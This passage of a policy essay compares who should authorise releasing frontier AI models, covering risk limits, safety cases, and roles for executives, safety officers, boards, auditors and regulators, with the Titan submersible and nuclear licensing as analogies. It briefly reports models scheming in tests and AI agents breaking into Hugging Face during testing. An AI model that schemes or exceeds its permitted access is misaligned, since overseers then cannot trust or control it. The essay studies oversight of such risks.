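The reply works only if extinction has a finite value. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive today and value each life at £2 million, the harm would be £16,000 trillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer would have to buy the £100 million safeguard if it lowered the chance of extinction by even 1 in 1.6 billion. Nobody could distinguish a reduction that small from none, so a finite value would not help the developer much.

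The value of £2 million per death was not meant for this purpose either. HSE bases its figure on the one used to appraise new road schemes. The figure is a value for reducing people's risk of death, not for a real person's life. Multiplying it by the number of people alive uses it far beyond the small risks it was designed for.

Withholding a model may also carry a tiny chance of extinction, for instance if the model would have helped to stop an engineered disease. An infinite loss is then possible either way, so the calculation cannot show which choice is better.

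A fixed limit avoids these problems because it doesn't multiply the probability by a value. The developer may not release a model if the chance of catastrophe is above a certain figure, however expensive that chance is to reduce. HSE believes society rejects some risks outright because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". Applied literally to AI, this principle would ban any model that could conceivably cause extinction, and people would argue about which models those were. A limit above zero would at least let developers release some of these models.

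### Proposals for a numerical limit

Regulators in other industries already use such limits. According to Behrens and Özcan, American nuclear operators must show that the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core is below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

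*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration in which a model is unacceptable if it has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. HSE's limit for industrial accidents that kill at least 50 people would be 1 in 100,000 per year if scaled in simple proportion to 1,000 deaths, so the AI figure is 100 times stricter.

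HSE's figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risks Parliament discussed and ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. As of June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind its limits. Ministers could set a limit for AI similarly, by debating a particular kind of model and deciding how much risk from it to tolerate.

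It would be much harder to show that a model met the limit. To be 95% sure from experience alone that the yearly chance was below 1 in 10 million, someone would have to watch for about 30 million years without seeing such an event. Aircraft makers don't rely on this kind of observation either. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one part of this. AI developers train their models instead of designing them part by part, so they have less evidence from engineering that a model is safe.

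Collman and colleagues think developers should publish numbers anyway. They want a developer to estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate, detect or control a dangerous ability, and the risk that remains after all its safeguards. They argue that established risk management requires a figure, "even if that number is itself a guess". They found no process for producing such estimates in the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so the policies implied more confidence than the companies could justify.

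Collman and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's March 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. They argue that a company in this position should report high uncertainty rather than leave the danger out. They contrast this with the oil industry, where a known risk has either a plan to reduce it or management's explicit sign-off, and where investigators try to turn unknown risks into known ones. An AI executive who signs off only the dangers listed in a policy has not decided whether to reduce or accept the others.

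OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the policies that Collman and colleagues reviewed, though Anthropic still states its main claims about misalignment in words rather than numbers. Collman and colleagues expect honest figures to show that the companies should stop, so they are not neutral about the result.

Ziosi and colleagues caution that a single score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Publishing a range would largely avoid this. Suppose the limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 10,000, and a developer put the chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The range would show that the risk might exceed the limit, which a rating of "low" would not. The law could require the pessimistic end of the range to be within the limit, which would stop the developer from releasing the model until it had reduced the risk or narrowed the range.

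HSE says its limits on individual risk rarely constrain companies, partly because most British industries keep risks well below them. AI has much less established good practice for keeping risks down, so a numerical limit would matter more for AI than it usually does in British industry, even though the risk estimates behind it would be less reliable.

### What AI safety cases add

A safety case cannot supply a missing probability of harm, but it can make the developer responsible for that gap before release. Buhl and colleagues explain that the starting assumption in a safety case is that a system is unsafe unless a convincing argument shows otherwise. The developer sets out where and how the model will run, what counts as safe enough, why the model meets that standard, and the evidence for each claim. Besides showing that it followed its own safety framework, the developer must explain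 why doing so makes the model safe enough.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case arguing that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The case allows for a year of better prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer needs a new case. A signatory could use the same condition to decide when their acceptance of the risk expires. This would suit Anthropic's July models, since METR rated their risk as low mainly because their abilities were limited.

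Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. AI safety cases mostly cover whether a finished model passes its tests, whereas a traditional safety case begins at the design stage and continues until the system is retired. In one published example, researchers claimed that an AI system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and gave evidence for this, but did not argue why that evidence was sufficient.

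The paper's approach is to record the decisions a developer makes while reducing a risk. If the risk is that a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, the developer might record that it cannot remove all the dangerous information from the training data. It might then train the model to refuse harmful requests, find that this is imperfect, and add further safety training. The person responsible then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The Coal Board had no such record in Edwards.

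Test results may not show how large the remaining risk is. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer may accept the rest as residual risk. But that figure measures how often a model schemed in tests, so an executive who accepts the remaining risk still does not know how likely the model is to scheme elsewhere, or how much damage it would do.

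There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective. Their effectiveness depends heavily on the reviewer, as the loss of the Nimrod aircraft showed. Someone reviewing a safety case for AI would need enough access to check the developer's argument, and more time than the AI Security Institute had with Astra.

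## The candidates for the authority, compared

Someone has to read the safety case and decide whether the company may deploy the model. Most frontier AI companies leave this decision to their own executives, and several are vague about who decides. A safety officer, the board, an outside auditor or the state could hold the authority instead, alone or together.

### What twelve companies have put in writing

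*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The criteria build on *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company can score up to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise earns more than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the companies' governance, another scored everything else, and two more checked the results.

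Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance was 20%, but a company that copied the best practice of each of the others would have scored 75%, the widest gap in the study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could borrow good governance from banks and nuclear operators but have not done so, whereas good ways of measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

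The companies did best on rules for deciding whether to go ahead, where nine of the twelve scored at least 50%. They did much worse on assigning responsibility. Only Microsoft explicitly gave named senior executives ownership of risks, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was zero.

These scores measure whether a company has described a procedure, not whether the procedure is sound. OpenAI scored 75% for its rules on going ahead, although they let its leadership decide without consulting its safety advisers. Three other companies show how much the arrangements vary:

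- Naver, a South Korean internet company, gives the final decision to its board or the risk management committee.
- G42, an Abu Dhabi company, has a governance board of four managers, including its general counsel and its head of technology risk. It also promises a yearly outside audit.
- Google DeepMind used to name three internal councils that reviewed its decisions. The next version of its framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function".

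Naver and G42 do not build the most capable models, so ambitious promises may be easier for them to make. SaferAI, which produced the study, also helped G42 write its framework. A company may also fail to do what it has written. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on its tests, although it had promised in its framework to share the results.

Some of this is out of date. The study scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced, and it predates both OpenAI's second framework and the White House commitment. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. But the commitment and the two companies' revisions leave the final decision with management.

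### Setting the limit and certifying the release

Arguments about who should decide often involve two different decisions. One is how much risk the public should have to bear, and the other is whether to certify that a particular release is within that limit. Different parties can make these decisions, as when a council sets the weight limit for a bridge and a haulier weighs the lorry to check that it complies.

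Campos and colleagues think regulators should in principle set the limit through a democratically legitimate process. Until they do, each developer should set and publish its own limit after consulting the public, and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries.

Some familiar disagreements disappear once setting the risk limit is separated from certifying that a model meets it. Developers object that officials do not understand the models well enough to decide, and critics reply that executives have no mandate to endanger the public. Both can be right, because the developers' objection is about certification and the critics' is about the limit. The argument over speed is similar, since certification has to keep up with releases, but a legislature could spend two years debating a limit that then applies to every model for a decade.

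People will still disagree about whether even a very small chance of human extinction is acceptable, though a legislature should settle that question, not a company launching a product. They will also disagree about whether a company can be trusted to certify its own model.

Setting the limit and judging whether a model meets it also stop being separate decisions if experts' estimates for the model fall on both sides of the limit, because whoever chooses which estimate to use decides whether the model passes. Lawmakers who want to set the limit therefore also have to say how to handle uncertainty in the estimates, or the certifier will in effect set the limit for them.

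Six criteria help compare the candidates: how well they know the system, whether they gain from its release, whether they can stop it, whether they answer personally for mistakes, whether they have standing to speak for third parties, and how fast they can act.

### The chief executive and the Titan submersible

The case for the chief executive is mainly practical, because nobody else can weigh a safety warning against the company's other work, move engineers onto the problem, and cancel a launch the same day. Dario Amodei used this power when he delayed Anthropic's next model. But a chief executive also stands to gain a great deal from going ahead, and can often dismiss the people who give the warnings.

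Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, did both. His company took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible whose hull was made of carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths. On 18 June 2023 the hull collapsed, killing Rush, who was piloting, and the four other people on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes years of warnings that he overrode.

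In March 2018, submersible experts drafted a letter warning that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, saw the draft and complained to the chairman of the committee behind it. In April 2019, an experienced submersible operator heard loud cracking on a test dive and told Rush that a flaw in the hull might spread. Rush continued the dives. OceanGate's director of engineering refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition, and an inspection found a large crack. OceanGate fired the director soon afterwards. The director said Rush told him that someone had to take responsibility for the hull and that it would not be Rush.

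OceanGate eventually retired the hull and built another. In 2022 its sensors recorded signs of serious damage to the new one, but the company did not act on them. Rush left the post of director of engineering empty for the 2023 season, so no engineering director could block the dives or alert the board. OceanGate's safety manual called for a director of safety, but investigators could not find anyone who had held the post, and several employees assumed it was Rush. The manual also required OceanGate to cancel a dive after three "strikes", or significant safety problems, but investigators found no dive that it had ever cancelled for this reason.

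Rush was personally answerable because he was on board. According to The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight*, investigators concluded that he was negligent and said they would have referred the case to the Justice Department if he had survived. But the threat of prosecution can add little deterrence for someone already risking his life and sure that the hull will hold. An AI executive who is equally sure of a model may also ignore the threat of punishment. The evidence from British banks does not settle how much that threat achieves.

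OceanGate was an exception among operators of commercial submersibles. It was short of money, and Rush advanced it $1.85 million in the year before the accident. Commercial submersibles in general had a strong safety record, which the Coast Guard attributes partly to established deep-sea protocols that OceanGate avoided. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that the company's structure and power dynamics hindered risk management, and that the Titan received no oversight from Canada's transport department. The comparison with other operators is therefore a stronger argument for outside checks than for leaving the decision to a chief executive.

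Large AI companies may have a similar problem with warnings. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

### A safety officer with a veto

OceanGate's director of engineering effectively had a veto in 2019, and he testified that it worked. A safety officer inside an AI company would have the same advantages, being able to talk to the people who ran the tests, see results that the company will not publish, and refuse within a day.

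The veto at OceanGate lasted only until Rush dismissed the person who used it. An AI company could prevent this by requiring the board, or a trust with no financial stake, to agree before anyone dismisses the officer. An empty post would also have to count as a refusal, because otherwise a chief executive could remove the veto by leaving it vacant, as Rush did.

Among the twelve companies, Stelling and colleagues found only one such officer, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. They could not tell whether the officer's role was to make decisions or to challenge them. The difference matters because someone who helps plan a release will find it hard to judge the plan impartially.

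Even a well-protected officer works for the company, probably owns shares in it, and has no claim to speak for a hospital that the model might endanger. Separating the limit from the certificate partly answers this objection, because a public body can decide what risk outsiders should accept, leaving the officer to judge only whether the evidence shows that the model meets that limit. The officer must still be honest and get honest reports from other staff, yet eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on encouraging and protecting employees who speak up.

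### A board committee or a trust

A board can overrule or replace the chief executive, which a safety officer cannot do. Naver's framework gives its board the final decision instead of a right to review it later. If the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic had the same power, their inaction would block a release instead of letting it go ahead.

Directors usually owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so they are less independent than they may look. The trustees of a trust such as Anthropic's are more independent because they have no financial stake in the company. But the people at risk choose neither the directors nor the trustees, and a committee spreads the blame for a bad decision across its members.

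Their main weakness is a lack of knowledge. Directors work part-time and mostly read what management sends them, and the Ajax programme showed how reassuring reports can become as they pass up through an organisation. A committee could reduce this problem by employing a few technical staff of its own and meeting the safety officer and outside testers without the chief executive present. It would still need a week or two for a serious review, which is reasonable for the few releases that cross a new capability threshold but too slow for every minor update.

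### An outside auditor

Auditors can bring experience from several companies and do not need the release to succeed. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders with employee-level access can learn enough to challenge a company's conclusions.

Companies can also ignore outside assessors. OceanGate advertised its links with Boeing, NASA and the University of Washington. The university's Applied Physics Laboratory withdrew after OceanGate dismissed its concerns about parts of the thrusters, and the project went on without it. *The AI control gap* (Vellante, 2026) similarly points out that the White House commitment creates no public authority to act on what an assessor finds.

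A law could let auditors block an AI release by requiring their certificate first, as some countries do with submersibles. Classification societies, which are private organisations, inspect vessels and certify that they meet technical standards. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Japan require this certification for submersibles, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, but the Titan was not registered in any country and had no certificate.

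The auditor would then have power over its own client, so how it is paid would matter more. A developer that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. A public body could instead assign auditors, collect the fees, and forbid developers to interfere with the findings. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere. Even with these safeguards, the auditor could vouch only for the quality of the evidence. It would have no more right than the company to decide how much risk the public should bear.

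### A regulator or a minister

Only candidates in public office can claim to act for third parties, at least within their own country. Matt Calkins, head of the software company Appian, told Vellante that nobody relies on a lawsuit after a nuclear meltdown to make power plants safe. Nuclear regulation also shows how the state can control a dangerous activity without taking it over.

In Britain, a company needs a site licence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965 before it may install or operate a reactor. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) grants the licence and sets its conditions. The company writes the safety case, runs the plant and remains responsible for its safety, even when ONR has given permission. But it must stop at certain hold points until ONR agrees that it may continue. Hold points can include starting construction, loading fuel and restarting a reactor after a periodic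 shutdown.

EDF Energy shut down a reactor at Hunterston B in Scotland in March 2018, and inspectors found more cracks in its graphite core than expected. EDF had to make a new safety case before the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) allowed the reactor to restart in August 2020, and then only for about six months of operation. In the terms used for AI, EDF had to certify that the reactor was safe, and ONR could refuse the certificate or limit how long its permission lasted.

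A delay of two and a half years would make a frontier AI model obsolete, so slowness is the most serious objection to licensing AI this way. But Campos and colleagues point out that a developer can model the risks, set its limits and plan its safeguards before the final training run, which leaves mainly the testing of the model itself. A regulator could review those plans during training and then check only the test results.

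A regulator's control also depends on what happens if it runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would make developers submit each model to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would therefore delay models without controlling them. Under nuclear licensing, a plant must wait until the regulator decides. Applying that rule to AI would protect the public better, but it would also let a slow or underfunded regulator block useful models for no good reason.

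The regulator needs less expertise than the developer, because the developer has to produce the evidence and the regulator only has to judge whether it is convincing. The Institute for Security and Technology also notes that there are only about five frontier developers, and suggests that with so few, a government team could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

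A minister has a stronger mandate than a regulator but is a poor choice to certify a model. Ministers rarely understand the tests, and they have political reasons to favour or punish particular companies. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres on the day the companies signed their safety commitment. Elected politicians are much better suited to setting the limit on acceptable risk, as long as they do it in public. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the administration reviewed its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it. People who cannot see the standard officials apply can hardly regard those officials as representing them.

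### Joint sign-off

Requiring several signatures could compensate for each candidate's weakness on some of the tests, but each signatory might rely on the others, as the companies and officials did with the Nimrod. Bankers similarly used shared decisions to avoid blame.

Joint sign-off works better if each person signs a different statement. The safety officer could certify that the tests were sound and that the report omits nothing important. The chief executive could certify that the company will keep its safeguards running and accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. A regulator could then confirm that the evidence meets the public limit. Investigators would start with the officer if the tests had missed a known flaw, and with the chief executive if the company had switched off a safeguard to save money. Campos and colleagues divide the work similarly, with one person responsible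 for each risk, a board that oversees management, and independent auditors who can challenge its decisions.

Each signatory would need the power to stop the release by refusing to sign. This makes joint sign-off slow, but the reviews can run at the same time. If the officer needs three days, the board ten and the regulator thirty, the reviews would take 30 days rather than 43. The number and rank of the signatories could also depend on the risk, as in the US military, so that a minor update needs only the officer's signature.

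| Candidate | Knowledge of the system | Independence from the gain | Power to stop | Personal answerability | Standing to speak for third parties | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | High, if staff speak freely | Very low | Full | Low unless a law adds it | None | Hours |
| Safety officer with a veto | High | Low | Full, if protected from dismissal | Clear, one named person | None | Days |
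| Board committee or trust | Moderate | Moderate, higher for a trust | Full, if its approval is required | Shared by the members | Little | Weeks |
| Outside auditor | Depends on access | Depends on who pays | Only if the law requires a certificate | Mostly reputation | None | Weeks |
| Regulator | Moderate, grows with access | High | Full, if the law grants it | Low for individual officials | Good, in one country | Weeks to years |
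| Minister | Low | High for money, low for politics | Full, if the law grants it | To Parliament and voters | Best, in one country | Unpredictable |
| Joint sign-off | High | Depends on the members | Any member can refuse | Clear if each signs a different statement | Good, if it includes a public body | That of the slowest member |

### Models used only inside the company

These arrangements are all easiest to apply to a product launch, which has a date and an announcement. A model that only the developer's staff use has neither. Engineers may start working with an early version while it is still training, give it more tools a few weeks later, and then let it run experiments overnight. Nobody has to decide to deploy it at any point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also being tested and were not on sale.

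Outsiders are the weakest candidates at this stage because auditors, regulators and part-time directors may not know that the model exists, while the chief executive and the safety officer do. This is also when the company gains most from speed, because a model that helps with AI research speeds up work on the next model. Leaving the decision to insiders therefore gives it to the people who know most about the model and have the strongest reason to use it.

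Hold points would help, because ONR's permissions apply long before a reactor sells any electricity. An AI developer could need permission before it starts a training run above a certain size, connects a highly capable model to the internet, or lets such a model change the code or training of its successors. Developers would not have to ask about each of their thousands of experiments, because a regulator could approve a class of work, such as any test in a sealed and monitored environment, and the safety officer could certify that each experiment belonged to it. Only work outside the approved classes would have to wait for separate permission.

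The regulator would still depend on the company to report honestly what it was doing. Inspectors with a right to enter the company and read its logs could check, much as METR did at Anthropic by invitation. Staff who can safely report a breach would be at least as important. In the Titan case, however, an OceanGate employee complained to the US workplace safety agency in 2018, and the Coast Guard considers the lack of a timely investigation a missed chance to intervene early. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) recommends a new agreement between the two agencies on how to handle such complaints.

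### Published weights

A board or regulator with the power to reverse a release loses most of that power once the weights are published, because nobody can recall the copies. Any check has to be done before the release, on the assumption that users will remove the safeguards.

Speed also matters much less when releasing an open model, because a month's delay postpones the benefits by only a month, while a mistaken release is permanent. The case for joint sign-off with a public body is therefore strongest here, at least for the most capable models. To avoid burdening universities and small companies, a legislature could let anyone publish models below a set level of dangerous ability without asking permission.

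A developer could get some of the evidence by first selling access to the model for six months. It would learn what criminals try to do with the model and how often they come back after a refusal, but not how much damage they could do without the refusals. Someone would still have to test a version with its safeguards removed.

No candidate does well on standing, because published weights can reach every country within hours and no regulator's mandate extends that far. A regulator also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model. A domestic developer will say that refusing sign-off achieves nothing if a foreign competitor is about to publish anyway. Sometimes that will be true, but the regulator should ask for evidence that the foreign model exists and is as dangerous, because every developer has a reason to predict that someone else will go first. An international agreement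 on how dangerous a published model may be would address the problem more directly, and each country could still certify its own developers' models.
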